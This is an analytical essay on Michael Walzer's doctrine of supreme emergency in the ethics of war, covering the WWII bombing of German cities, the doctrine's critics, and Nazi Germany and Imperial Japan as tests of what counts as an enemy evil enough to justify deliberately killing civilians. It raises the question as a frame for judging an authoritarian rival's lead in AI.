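# Is an authoritarian AI rival comparable to Nazi Germany? Supreme emergency and the Chinese Communist Party

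## Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is a danger so close and so terrible that, to escape it, a community may override the rights of innocent people. The phrase comes from Winston Churchill, who was the minister in charge of the British navy in 1939. He wanted to lay mines in the coastal waters of Norway, a neutral country, because German ships carried Swedish iron ore home through those waters in winter. Mining them would break international law and might well drag Norway into the war. Churchill told the Cabinet that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small nations, and that "the letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" the people who defend it.

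The American political theorist Michael Walzer turned the phrase into a doctrine in his book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought Churchill's wording was "rhetorical heightening", which Churchill used to overcome his colleagues' scruples. But Walzer also found in it the argument that there is a danger beyond the ordinary dangers of war, and that meeting it may require exactly what the rules of war forbid.

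Walzer's version is much narrower than Churchill's, and by Walzer's standard Churchill was wrong to make the first appeal to supreme emergency, over the mining of Norwegian waters. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Britain still had full confidence in its navy. The mining was an attempt to gain a quick advantage. The British laid the mines on April 8, 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore shipments continued. Britain did not face a supreme emergency until a few months later.

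### The rule to which it is an exception

Walzer uses the term "war convention" for the rules, customs, professional codes and laws by which people judge the conduct of armies. The convention allows soldiers to kill one another at almost any time, whichever side has the better cause, but forbids anyone to aim at civilians. Walzer bases the ban on aiming at civilians on individual rights. Everyone has a right not to be attacked, and a person loses it only by becoming dangerous to others. Soldiers have lost this right, and workers in a tank factory have partly lost it. The enemy may bomb those workers in the factory if there is no other way to stop the tanks, but not at home. Workers who make canned food for the army keep the right, because soldiers would have to eat in peacetime too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war gives the saturation bombing of residential areas as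 its example of a breach of the ban.

Civilians still die in wars that respect this rule. An army may attack a military target knowing that people nearby will die, provided it does not intend their deaths and the harm is not out of proportion to the gain. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect. Walzer tightens it by asking soldiers to accept some extra risk themselves to spare civilians. A government needs to appeal to supreme emergency only if it wants to kill civilians on purpose.

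Walzer spends much of his book arguing against what he calls the sliding scale, the view that the side with the better cause may do more in war ("the more justice, the more right"). The justice of one side's cause does not reduce the rights of a child on the other side. And since soldiers generally believe their own cause is just, the scale would erode the rule protecting civilians in every war. Absolutists take the opposite view and would keep the rule whatever the consequences. Walzer doubts that most people could believe this when the life of a whole community is at stake.

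Walzer's own maxim is to do justice unless the heavens are "(really) about to fall". The rule applies in full until the last minute and then gives way all at once. He illustrates this with the Duke of Sung, a Chinese ruler who lost a battle in 638 BC because he would not attack an enemy army while it was crossing a river. Mao Zedong mocked the Duke's "asinine ethics". Walzer answers that "we are all the Duke of Sung" where our own rules are concerned, until the very last minute.

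### The two tests

A danger must pass two tests to count as a supreme emergency. It must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind" (the nature test), and it must be close (the imminence test). Alex Bellamy points out in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004) that the imminence test requires both that the danger be present and real and that leaders have no other way of averting it.

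People at war seldom agree about how serious a danger is, so they tend to justify extreme measures by how close it is. Walzer's example is the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who said in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has, whatever he has promised. But every losing army has its back to the wall, so the case for extreme measures depends on what defeat would bring. Walzer lists a small loss of territory, embarrassment for the leaders, heavy indemnities, a new political system, the end of national independence, and the exile or murder of millions. Avoiding an indemnity would not justify massacring civilians. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law", but on Walzer's reading the most Germany stood to lose was Alsace-Lorraine, some African colonies and the like.

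The nature test is not enough on its own either. However evil an enemy is, killing the innocent is not justified while there are other ways to fight and win. Churchill's case for mining Norwegian waters failed for this reason. Walzer accepts that defeating Hitler was already a moral necessity in 1939, but he denies that it required violating Norway's neutrality.

The nature test is hard to apply because governments at war nearly always describe their enemies as horrifying. Walzer recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric" and uses Nazism as the touchstone for judging such claims. Brian Orend, in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?* (2005), remarks that Nazi Germany is Walzer's "favourite, and only, example" of an aggressor that meets the test.

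A single example makes it difficult to tell where the line falls. Walzer thinks that a threat to enslave or exterminate one nation would be enough for a supreme emergency, even if the rest of the world were safe, though he says so with "hesitation and worry". He admits that he cannot fully explain why a nation in such an emergency may kill innocent people to save itself, when a person may not kill a bystander to save his own life. His best explanation is that the murder of individuals, terrible as it is, leaves a world that the rest of us can bear, while the enslavement or massacre of a whole people does not.

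Orend sets a stricter test. He requires public proof that the aggressor is about to win, and similar proof that it would then go beyond crushing the victim's sovereignty to a policy of widespread massacre and enslavement. Walzer himself later set the threshold at "communal death" and wrote of the "ongoingness of the community" in his essay "Emergency Ethics", which is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. A conqueror who killed few people but ended a nation's institutions and whole way of life might cause communal death, but this would fall short of massacre and enslavement. *Just and Unjust Wars* does not resolve the question, because Walzer lists the end of national independence just before mass murder but never says whether it meets the threshold. Anyone who wants to extend the doctrine to a new enemy first has to choose between these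 readings.

### The bombing of German cities

Walzer examines one case in which he thinks both tests were met, Britain's position from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Britain had lost its main ally on the continent and had no army that could land there. It could attack Germany only with Bomber Command, the air force's bomber fleet.

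The bombers could operate effectively only at night, and their navigation was poor. A British study in 1941 found that, of the planes that had attacked their targets (about two-thirds of those sent), only one in three had dropped its bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The smallest target such a force could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city. This rules out double effect as a defence, because a commander could hardly claim that he was aiming at an aircraft factory and regretted the damage around it when his bombers were unlikely to hit the factory.

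British bombing orders changed accordingly. In June 1940 a directive still required crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews were told to aim at the center of a city. By early 1942 the orders specified built-up areas and expressly excluded dockyards and aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, proposed making working-class housing the main target and calculated that bombing could make a third of Germans homeless by 1943. According to Walzer, the whole campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

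Walzer dismisses the idea that bombing German cities was fair retaliation for the bombing of London. He cites a 1941 opinion poll in which about three-quarters of people in rural northern districts, which had barely been bombed, wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 percent in central London. The only defence he takes seriously is the military one. He asks readers to imagine being in power in 1940 and to suppose that, without the bombing of cities, the chance of ever defeating Germany would fall drastically. The choice is then whether to wager a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi victory.

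Walzer would take the wager, on conditions. The leader must have studied the case as closely as possible, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and his fear must be neither hysterical nor self-serving. If there is a reasonable chance of another way, he must take that instead. Walzer declines to put numbers on these conditions, saying only that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. This is an uncomfortably loose standard for permitting so much. Because one side of the wager is "immeasurable", a small improvement in the odds could seem to justify almost anything. The requirement to exhaust other means limits this reasoning.

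That demand also ended the permission. In July 1942 Churchill observed that shattering Germany by bombing had been the answer "when we were fighting alone", and that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had since opened "other possibilities". Walzer argues that Nazism was as evil in 1943 as in 1940, but Britain now had other ways to beat it, so the raids on cities should have stopped. They went on until the spring of 1945, and Walzer concludes that the great majority of the German civilians they killed died without moral justification.

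The case for continuing the bombing was that it would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument even if the arithmetic was right. To kill 278,966 civilians, he writes, using an invented number, to spare a larger number of other people is a "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act". He applies the same reasoning to Hiroshima. He holds that saving lives on balance or winning sooner is never enough reason to bomb civilians, and that the alternative has to be catastrophe.

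### Why guilt remains

Walzer holds that even if the bombing was right in 1941, the British still did something wrong. A leader in a supreme emergency overrides the rights of the people he kills but does not cancel them. He has to override them because they are "still standing" at that moment. German civilians had the same claim not to be bombed as French civilians. Walzer suggests imagining that Britain could have stopped Hitler only by destroying French cities, full of people it was fighting to free. He thinks most of us would find that harder to approve, and that the difference shows how easily we discount the rights of people on the enemy's side.

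Walzer calls the leaders who give such orders "murderers, though in a good cause". He wants some public acknowledgment of the wrong, though not a trial. After the war, Britain gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, which Walzer considers a poor substitute for such an acknowledgment. He says it would have been better for Churchill to tell the country about the wrong done to secure its survival.

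Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, the idea that a politician may sometimes be right to do what is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the obvious objection, which the philosopher Kai Nielsen pressed hardest, that this is simply confused, since a leader who chooses the lesser evil may feel guilty without being guilty. Walzer has called his own position "provocative and paradoxical". Whether or not the position is coherent, the guilt has a practical effect, because a government that regards the killing as murder has much more reason to stop as soon as it can than one that regards it as simply justified.

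### The critics

Bellamy would abolish the exception. He argues that if civilians can lose their protection because of what their government does, their right was always conditional, and Walzer has slipped back into the utilitarianism he attacks elsewhere. He also thinks the exception weakens the most widely accepted rule in the law of war, which the Geneva Conventions state without any such proviso. Finally, he worries about who else could use it. Serb leaders in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia would mean the massacre of Serbs. Bellamy finds the argument implausible but thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for someone to make it.

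The other two objections are historical. The first is that the choice Britain faced in 1940 resulted from twenty years of bad planning. Bellamy shows that the British air force had favoured bombing cities since the First World War and had neglected officers such as John Slessor, who lectured in the early 1930s on using aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines. The second is that the bombing was poor strategy. It would have done nothing to stop an invading army, and German production in July 1944 was more than three times what it had been in February 1942.

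These historical points weaken Walzer's example more than his doctrine. If Britain had other means of defending itself, it failed the imminence test and, by Walzer's own rule, should not have bombed the cities. He could concede this and keep the doctrine, but he would then have no clear example of a justified breach. The charge of inconsistency is more serious, and Walzer partly accepts it, allowing that supreme emergency may show the "ultimate incoherence" of the theory of war. In *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, William Lund (2011) defends him, arguing that the exception is "tightly cabined" and fits both his pluralism about moral values and the weight he gives to political community.

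Bellamy's alternative is also less strict than it sounds. He would forbid any deliberate attack on civilians, but in an emergency he would let armies striking important military targets accept almost any number of unintended civilian deaths. He would even consider small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. He admits that he cannot prove fewer civilians would die this way.

Orend thinks an absolute ban is unrealistic and irresponsible, since a government's first duty is to protect its citizens from massacre and enslavement. But unlike Walzer, he does not call the breach right. He sees a supreme emergency as a moral tragedy in which every option open to the leader, including holding back, is a severe wrong. In his view, duress may excuse a leader who kills innocent people to save his own, but nothing justifies the killing. The philosopher Igor Primoratz finds both positions unsatisfactory.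 In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2010), he calls Walzer's view too vague to accept and proposes a similar but much stricter threshold, under which deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong".

An absolutist can stop here, because he holds that the permission never applies, however evil the enemy. The following sections assume that the doctrine is sound. They ask what about Nazi Germany met the nature test, and whether the Chinese Communist Party would also meet the test if it gained a commanding lead in artificial intelligence.

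## What made Nazism the defining case

The nature test rests on one example, Nazism, which Walzer describes in a single paragraph. Near the start of his chapter on supreme emergency, he writes that he "obviously cannot offer an account of Nazism in these pages" and that readers hardly need one. He thinks it is enough to point to what people lived through under Nazi rule. He presents his description as an assumption, made on behalf of everyone who believed during the war, and still believed a third of a century later, that Nazism was an ultimate threat. He expects his readers to be "united in fear and abhorrence".

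Walzer's appeal to shared abhorrence was a reasonable shortcut in 1977, since few of his readers doubted that Nazism was evil. It establishes that Nazi Germany passes the test, but not which of its features made it pass. Anyone comparing another regime with Nazi Germany needs to know those features, and finding them requires checking each part of Walzer's few sentences against what the Nazis planned and did.

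### The words of the description

Walzer calls Nazism "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives". The word "everything" excludes most of what states lose in wars, such as a province or a colony, and "our" includes people far from the countries Germany occupied. He then calls it "an ideology and a practice of domination", which distinguishes it from the many sects that had murderous doctrines but no means to act on them, and from the many armies that committed massacres no doctrine required. He describes this domination as "so murderous" and "so degrading even to those who might survive", which makes the condition of the survivors part of the evil, along with the number of the dead.

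Walzer describes Nazism as "evil objectified in the world," in "a form so potent and apparent" that there was nothing to do but fight it. "Objectified" is obscure, but the plainest reading is that the evil had grown from a set of opinions into a state with an army, a police force and camps. That state was strong enough to get its way, and outsiders could see what it was doing.

The passage describes four features of Nazism. The Nazis had murderous aims toward whole peoples, meant to degrade those they left alive, had ambitions well beyond one country, and had already shown that they would act. The passage does not mention one-party rule, censorship or the end of free elections. Nazi Germany had all of these, but so did several other states in the 1930s, and Walzer's case does not rely on them.

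### What the Nazis planned and did

German officials wrote down their murderous aims. On May 2, 1941, seven weeks before the invasion of the Soviet Union, senior officials met to discuss feeding the German army from Soviet farms. Their minutes record that tens of millions of people would undoubtedly starve if Germany took what it needed. Guidelines of May 23 added that many tens of millions in the region would become superfluous and would have to die or move to Siberia. Historians call this the Hunger Plan. The army never had enough troops to cut off whole regions from food, so it carried out only part of the plan. It did besiege Leningrad, where between 600,000 and a million civilians died, and by February 1942 about two million captured Soviet soldiers had died in German captivity.

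Generalplan Ost, or General Plan for the East, set out what Germany would do in Eastern Europe after winning the war. Planners working for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, drafted several versions between 1940 and 1942. Erhard Wetzel, an official in the ministry for the occupied East, summarized and criticized one in April 1942. By his account, the SS meant to remove about 31 million people over some thirty years, including 80 to 85 percent of all Poles. It would send most of them to western Siberia and settle Germans on their land. The SS began carrying out the plan in the Zamość district of Poland in November 1942 and drove out around 100,000 people there.

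The Nazis came much closer to fully carrying out their plans for the Jews. German units began shooting Jews in the occupied Soviet Union in June 1941 and were wiping out whole communities by the end of the summer. On January 20, 1942, officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of all the Jews of Europe, whom they estimated at 11 million. By 1945 the Germans and their collaborators had killed about six million Jews, roughly two-thirds of Europe's prewar Jewish population.

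Himmler set out his intentions for the survivors in a May 1940 memorandum on the peoples of the East. Their children would get four years of school, where they would learn to count to 500 at most, to write their names, and to believe that God commanded them to obey Germans. Himmler did not think they needed to read. By August 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion.

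The plans also reached beyond the countries Germany controlled. The Wannsee list includes 330,000 Jews in England, which Germany had failed to invade, and the Jews of neutral Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Ireland. Germany's plans for the British population as a whole were harsh, but they included nothing like Generalplan Ost. An army directive of September 1940 provided for interning able-bodied men aged 17 to 45 and sending them to the continent, and the SS compiled a list of more than 2,000 people to arrest.

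Most of this evidence dates from after the summer of 1940, when Walzer thinks Britain's emergency began. In the same memorandum of May 1940, Himmler even rejected the physical extermination of a people as un-German and impossible. The British Cabinet could not have known about the Hunger Plan or the Wannsee list, because neither existed yet. It did know about Hitler's published beliefs, the persecution of the German Jews, the pogrom of November 1938, the terror in occupied Poland and the countries Germany had conquered. It had to forecast from these what a final German victory would mean, and its forecast was right, if anything too mild. In August 1941 Churchill told radio listeners that the Germans were committing "a crime without a name" in the Soviet Union.

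The nature test has always involved prediction, so a critic cannot dismiss a comparison with the Nazis merely because the feared crimes have not happened yet. But in 1940 the prediction was based on years of Nazi conduct as well as on Nazi doctrine. A forecast based only on what a government might do with more power would be much weaker.

### A threshold, an extreme or an illustration

Walzer's wording leaves unclear how closely another danger must resemble Nazism to count as a supreme emergency. He says the example can help explain why "lesser threats might not" qualify, which suggests that Nazism is the threshold. He also places it "at the outer limits of exigency", which could mean that it is an extreme case and that less extreme dangers could qualify too. And he claims to be drawing only "the rough contours of the map", as if Nazism were an illustration.

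Walzer imagines a Nazi danger to Britain alone and would still count it as a supreme emergency. This rules out the first of these readings, at least in its simplest form, because a danger much smaller in scale than Nazism can still qualify. His reason is that "the survival and freedom of political communities" are "the highest values of international society". Nazism challenged these values on a grand scale, he says, but narrower challenges have similar moral consequences "if they are of the same kind".

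The comparison now depends on what counts as the same kind, which Walzer does not define. The threat he imagines to Britain is enslavement or extermination, but the values he appeals to are survival and freedom, and a country can lose its freedom without suffering either fate. Some of his other phrases are even looser. When he contrasts Britain's position with the American decision to bomb Hiroshima, he says the British feared that Germany would "win the war, establish tyrannical rule, slaughter their opponents". Many ordinary dictatorships have slaughtered their opponents. He also says Churchill spoke "the exact truth" in warning that a German victory would be fatal to the independence of Europe's small countries. The chapter ends with a defeat "likely to bring disaster to a political community", a phrase that could cover very different outcomes.

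In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Igor Primoratz counts four thresholds in Walzer's book and his later essay "Emergency Ethics". The highest is a threat to morality itself. The next two are the extermination or enslavement of many peoples and of a single people, and the lowest is a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. Primoratz rejects the highest and the lowest. He finds a threat to morality itself unintelligible, since even in Nazi and Soviet camps both prisoners and guards went on making moral judgments. And if a threat to a community's freedom means only that a state may lose its independence, he thinks it falls far short of justifying the killing of civilians on a large scale. He argues that some states have no moral legitimacy and the world may be better off without them, and that even when a legitimate state loses its independence,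 its people do not lose "everything decent" in their lives.

### How strict the test should be

Of the thresholds that keep the exception, Primoratz's is the strictest. He notes that "enslavement" can mean ancient slavery, the serfdom the Nazis planned for eastern Europe, or the Cold War idea of "enslaved nations" under communism. He drops enslavement from the list because people would prefer any of these to extermination, and slaves can hope for freedom later. He keeps extermination and adds the expulsion of a people from its land, because a people without a homeland can hardly carry on its institutions and way of life. He finds it strange that Walzer never considers expulsion. This is slightly unfair, since Walzer's list of what defeat can mean ends with "the exile or murder of millions of people", but Walzer doesn't develop the point.

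A threshold this high may exclude Britain in 1940. Primoratz reports this objection from Stephen Nathanson, who argues that Britain did not itself face extermination or enslavement. German plans for Britain support Nathanson's claim for most of the population, but not for British Jews. One could reply that Britain was also fighting for the peoples of eastern Europe, but Primoratz does not make this argument. He says that if the bombing of German cities does not meet the narrow test, we should give up the example and keep the test, and he regards the bombing as an unmitigated atrocity.

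In *The Law of Peoples*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) accepts the supreme emergency exception and says he does not depart from Walzer in any significant respect, but he gives different reasons. He thinks Germany could not be allowed to win because Nazism threatened "incalculable moral and political evil for civilized life everywhere", and because the history of constitutional democracy and its place in Europe were at stake. He does not mention Britain's survival as a community when explaining the exception, so it is doubtful whether he would extend it to a single country facing destruction while the rest of the world was safe.

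For Rawls, the "peculiar evil of Nazism" lay in how Hitler saw his enemies. Hitler recognized no possibility of a political relationship with them and meant to rule them by terror and force. The campaign in the Soviet Union was a war of destruction, and at times of extermination, in which any original inhabitants who remained would be serfs. When Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and others protested that Germany could not win the war that way, Hitler refused to listen, which suggests that he did not treat brutality simply as a means of winning.

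Rawls argued that the Holocaust "might have happened anywhere such a state came to be", meaning a powerful totalitarian and militaristic state with a charismatic leader and incessant propaganda. He was disagreeing with the historian Daniel Goldhagen, who traced the Holocaust to a centuries-old German hatred of Jews. If Rawls was right, it makes sense to look for later equivalents of Nazism, and the search should focus on how a state works rather than which nation runs it.

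Yitzhak Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, explains Nazism's special status almost entirely by its ideology. He is responding to a puzzle posed by the philosopher Daniel Statman. Suppose a large, evil state is about to exterminate a small, decent community, which can save itself only with weapons that would kill more innocent people than it has members. People who accept the supreme emergency exception usually think it applies here too, so its purpose cannot be to save the greatest number of lives. Statman argues that self-defense cannot justify it either, because the street cleaners and children of the aggressor state are not responsible for the threat. He concludes that the exception has no moral basis.

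Benbaji replies that some killings are worse than others even when the numbers are equal. He calls a killing dehumanizing if the killer believes his victims have no moral worth and takes himself to be doing good by acting on that belief. Someone who murders for an inheritance need not believe this. The Nazis did believe it, and they built a plan for world domination on it. Benbaji quotes Avishai Margalit and Gabriel Motzkin, who wrote that the Germans "denied the idea of a common humanity both theoretically and practically". He thinks that because an asteroid dehumanizes nobody, the United States would not be permitted to save New York from one by deflecting it onto Libya, even with hundreds of thousands of lives at stake.

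This captures something that a count of the dead leaves out, and it fits Walzer's remark about degradation. But it oddly implies that a people a conqueror means to exterminate only for its land would have a weaker claim to the exception than a people he despises. It is hard to believe that the victims' rights depend so much on the killer's state of mind. Benbaji also acknowledges an objection that he leaves to another paper. If preventing dehumanization justifies the killing, then a small number of innocent deaths should be acceptable to prevent a small dehumanizing massacre. The exception would then no longer be confined to emergencies, so scale has to matter as well.

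### Who may appeal to the doctrine

Walzer discusses supreme emergency as a problem for states, and the philosopher C. A. J. Coady accuses him of bias toward them. As Primoratz recounts the argument, Coady asks why a state may invoke the exception when a rebel movement that speaks for a people may not. He then asks, half seriously, about large corporations that support many people's livelihoods. Each extension reduces what he calls the "rarity value" of the exception, on which its appeal depends. Coady would rather abolish the exception than extend it. Primoratz accepts the charge of bias but doesn't agree that the exception should be abolished. He speaks of "peoples" instead of states, so a stateless people facing extermination has the same claim to the exception as any government.

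Walzer later added a remark to a reprinted essay, conceding that terrorism by a non-state group might be justified in a supreme emergency, but only against a threat of genocide. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* mentions this in a footnote, but it deserves more attention, because Walzer requires a threat of genocide for stateless groups while still speaking of survival and freedom for states. He may have meant the same standard for both. If he did not, he needs to explain why a people with a state may kill civilians to avoid something less than genocide when a stateless people may not.

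Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether the doctrine is neutral, so that an enemy could use it too. Walzer's premises make this hard to deny, because he holds that political communities in general have a right to survive. Sorell (2013), in *Walzer on Community and Emergency*, notes that this includes illiberal communities as long as they refrain from murder, slavery and serious coercion, and he criticizes Walzer for being too sympathetic to illiberal ways of life. Nathanson makes a similar point about a vague threshold, remarking that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States as an ultimate threat to everything decent in their lives.

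If a threat to a country's political order is enough to justify a claim of supreme emergency, Beijing could invoke it against an American lead in AI as readily as Washington could against a Chinese one. Under a stricter test that requires a threat of massacre, enslavement or expulsion, neither government could invoke it without evidence that the other intended something of that kind.

Waldron also asks whether the stakes are the extinction of one society or of a whole civilization, which is roughly where Walzer and Rawls differ. He warns against reading Walzer as proposing an amendment to the laws of war. He thinks Walzer is thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable have broken down. This description fits the chapter's tone and may explain why the threshold is so blurred, but it does not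 help a government decide whether a particular enemy qualifies.

### One conquest, two verdicts

Suppose a powerful state is about to defeat a small democracy. It will abolish the parliament, appoint a governor, take over the newspapers and imprison a few thousand opponents, but it will kill very few people. Everyone else will keep their homes, jobs, language and religion. Suppose also that the danger passes the imminence test, and that the democracy's only remaining defense is to bomb the enemy's cities. Does the danger also pass the nature test?

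On a strict reading of supreme emergency, conquest by an authoritarian AI rival clearly does not qualify. Primoratz would find neither extermination nor expulsion. Brian Orend would also reject the claim, because he requires a policy of widespread massacre and enslavement. So would Benbaji, unless the conqueror acted from a belief that the conquered had no moral worth. On a loose reading, the democracy is permitted to bomb civilians because it is about to lose its freedom as a political community, which Walzer ranks among the highest values of international society.

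Rawls's view of this example is harder to determine. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) says that a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the enemy's terms were moderate, did not humiliate them and looked forward to "a workable and decent political relationship". Hitler ruled out such terms. Permanent rule by a foreign governor is hardly moderate, so Rawls would not necessarily tell the democracy to surrender. But a reason to refuse surrender does not by itself justify massacring civilians, and the conqueror in this example does not threaten civilized life everywhere. If he were about to end constitutional democracy across the world, one of Rawls's two reasons for the exception would apply, but the other might not. Rawls does not say whether one would be enough.

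Walzer's later standard of communal death is somewhat narrower than the loose reading. It requires more than a threat to a community's "present territorial extension or governmental structure", so a change of government would not be enough, even if foreigners imposed it. But a conqueror who also banned the language, closed the places of worship and took children from their parents to raise them as his own people could destroy the community in two generations while killing few people. On this version of Walzer's view, that threat would be a supreme emergency. It would still not qualify under most strict readings, although the removal of children is a reason to hesitate before accepting that conclusion.

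Denmark under German occupation came fairly close to the milder version. Germany invaded in April 1940 but left the king, government and parliament in place, and the Danes held a parliamentary election as late as March 1943. Few people would argue that Denmark could rightly have massacred German civilians in 1940 to avoid those three years. But the leniency depended entirely on Germany. In August 1943 the Germans declared martial law and the Danish government stopped functioning. A few weeks later the Germans tried to deport the country's Jews, most of whom escaped to Sweden. A mild occupation is weak evidence that the danger is small if the occupier has a murderous ideology and nobody can stop him from changing his mind.

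The strict reading better suits the doctrine's original purpose. The doctrine permits the deliberate killing of children, and most wars of conquest have threatened somebody's self-government. If a threat to self-government were enough, the exception would apply so often that little would be left of the rule. The loose reading still cannot be ignored, because it has real support in Walzer's text and a danger of permanent foreign domination would meet its standard more easily.

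### Four questions for a supposed equivalent

A comparison with another regime should begin with what that regime intends for the peoples it would rule if it won. The Nazis intended to kill some of the peoples they would rule, expel others and keep the rest as serfs. An ambition to be the strongest power, or to make other governments obey, is not an aim of this kind on the strict reading, but it could be on the loose reading if obedience meant the end of a community's political life.

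**Ideology** affects how stable those aims are. A government that represses people to stay in power may relent when repression stops being useful. Hitler continued the terror in the East even after he was told it was losing him the war. The important distinction is between a doctrine that denies certain people any moral standing and one that treats them as opponents who can earn safety by submitting. A regime with the second kind of doctrine may be very bad to live under, but it leaves open the political relationship that Hitler refused.

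Another factor is **conduct**, or what the regime has already done where it had power. In the preface to the 2006 edition, Walzer writes that states must respond to "the evil that they are doing", not to evil that they are capable of doing or have done in the past. He is discussing when a state may start a war, so the remark does not settle what counts as a supreme emergency. In 1940 the British did forecast what the Nazis would do, but they based that forecast on what the Nazis had already done in Poland. A comparable forecast about another government would need evidence of comparable conduct.

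The last question is **reach**, meaning how many people the regime could subject to its plans and whether anyone could stop it. Walzer's case of a threat to Britain alone shows that the threat need not extend to the whole world, but it must extend to a whole people, and the regime must be able to carry it out. On the strict reading, reach cannot replace the other three, because every dominant power has it, including those that do not exterminate anyone.

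## Imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as tests of the standard

Imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union each caused the deaths of millions of civilians in the same era as Nazi Germany. The United States fought Japan and allied itself with the Soviet Union, and Walzer places neither regime in the same category as the Nazis. If he is right, a government can kill on a vast scale without meeting the nature test.

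### The verdict on Japan

The atomic bombs of August 1945 killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Dissent's *70 Years After Hiroshima* (2015). The usual defense of the bombings is that they made an invasion unnecessary. American planners thought that invading Japan's main islands might cause up to a million more American casualties, and they had just seen nearly all of the 120,000 men in the Japanese garrison on Okinawa fight to the death. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued that no one in his position could have refused a weapon that might save so many lives.

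Walzer replies that the invasion was an American choice. It followed from the demand for unconditional surrender, which he thinks the United States should never have made of Japan. Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than Germany's, so it was enough to defeat them. How they governed at home was a matter for the Japanese people. The United States therefore owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation, and using the bomb without attempting it was "a double crime".

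Rawls agrees about Hiroshima, calling the atomic bombing and the earlier firebombing of Japanese cities great evils. He says that an invasion was unnecessary because the war was effectively over, and he faults President Truman for failing as a statesman. He holds that the exemption for extreme crisis "never held at any time" for the United States in its war with Japan. He also says that both Germany and Japan wanted to dominate and exploit the peoples they conquered, but that only Germany wanted to enslave them, if not exterminate them.

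Hiroshima is of little use for understanding the nature test. By August 1945 Japan had lost its navy and its outer islands, so the bombing would have failed the imminence test even if Nazis had governed Japan. Walzer's remark about ordinary expansion matters more than the Hiroshima case, because in it he measures another regime against the Nazi standard. He does so in a single clause, without discussing what Japan had done in Asia.

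### What Japan did in Asia

Walzer hardly mentions the Chinese dead in his pages on Hiroshima. They come up when he quotes Arthur Compton, a scientific adviser to the American government, who cited "the millions of Chinese who died during the Japanese invasion" as proof that war is always hell.

Japanese troops took Nanjing, then China's capital, on December 13, 1937. The Allied tribunal in Tokyo later found that the troops murdered more than 200,000 civilians and prisoners in and around the city in six weeks, and committed about 20,000 rapes in the first month. The Chinese government puts the death toll at 300,000, while some historians put it well below 100,000. In north China, the Japanese army fought communist guerrillas with sweeps that the Chinese called "kill all, burn all, loot all". The Japanese historian Himeta Mitsuyoshi estimated that these sweeps killed 2.7 million civilians.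 An army unit near Harbin, in Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners, whom its staff called "logs", in experiments with disease.

Estimates of all Chinese deaths in the war range from about 14 million to 20 million. These totals include soldiers and many people whom the Japanese army did not kill directly, such as the two million or more who starved in Henan province in 1942 and 1943.

Other occupied peoples suffered too. By a common estimate, Japan shipped some 270,000 labourers from Java to other parts of its empire, and only about 52,000 came home. Japanese and French requisitions contributed to a famine in northern Vietnam that killed somewhere between several hundred thousand and two million people. About 27 percent of Western prisoners of war died in Japanese captivity, compared with 4 percent of those whom Germany and Italy held. (Germany treated Soviet prisoners far worse than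 that.)

"Ordinary" is a bad word for this record, but Walzer may have meant that Japan killed to win territory, resources and obedience, as conquerors usually have, and not to exterminate the Chinese. In *'Supreme emergency' revisited* (2013), the blogger LFC finds the question debatable. LFC writes that Japan, though often a brutal occupier, had nothing equivalent to the Holocaust and presumably nothing like Germany's plan to empty eastern Europe. One reader replied that it probably made little difference to the dead Chinese whether they were victims of genocide or of "some less esoteric crime".

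LFC's guess about the plans is roughly right. The nearest Japanese counterpart to Generalplan Ost is a long secret report that welfare ministry researchers finished in 1943 and the American historian John Dower later brought to wide attention. It envisaged Japanese settlers across Asia and a permanent hierarchy of peoples with the Japanese at the top, but it did not propose to exterminate the others. In public, however, Japan and its Asian allies issued a declaration in November 1943 that called for the abolition of racial discrimination.

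### Two ways to read the Japanese case

The case could mean that mass atrocity alone does not meet the nature test, or that Walzer misjudged Japan and the standard is lower than his judgment implies.

On the first reading, even many millions of deaths do not meet the standard unless the regime also intends to destroy or enslave whole peoples. Primoratz could accept that Japan falls short, since its rulers did not plan to exterminate the Chinese or expel them from China. Orend may not be able to, because the sweeps in north China and forced labour across the empire look very much like the policy of massacre and enslavement that he requires. So a strict standard does not automatically exclude Japan.

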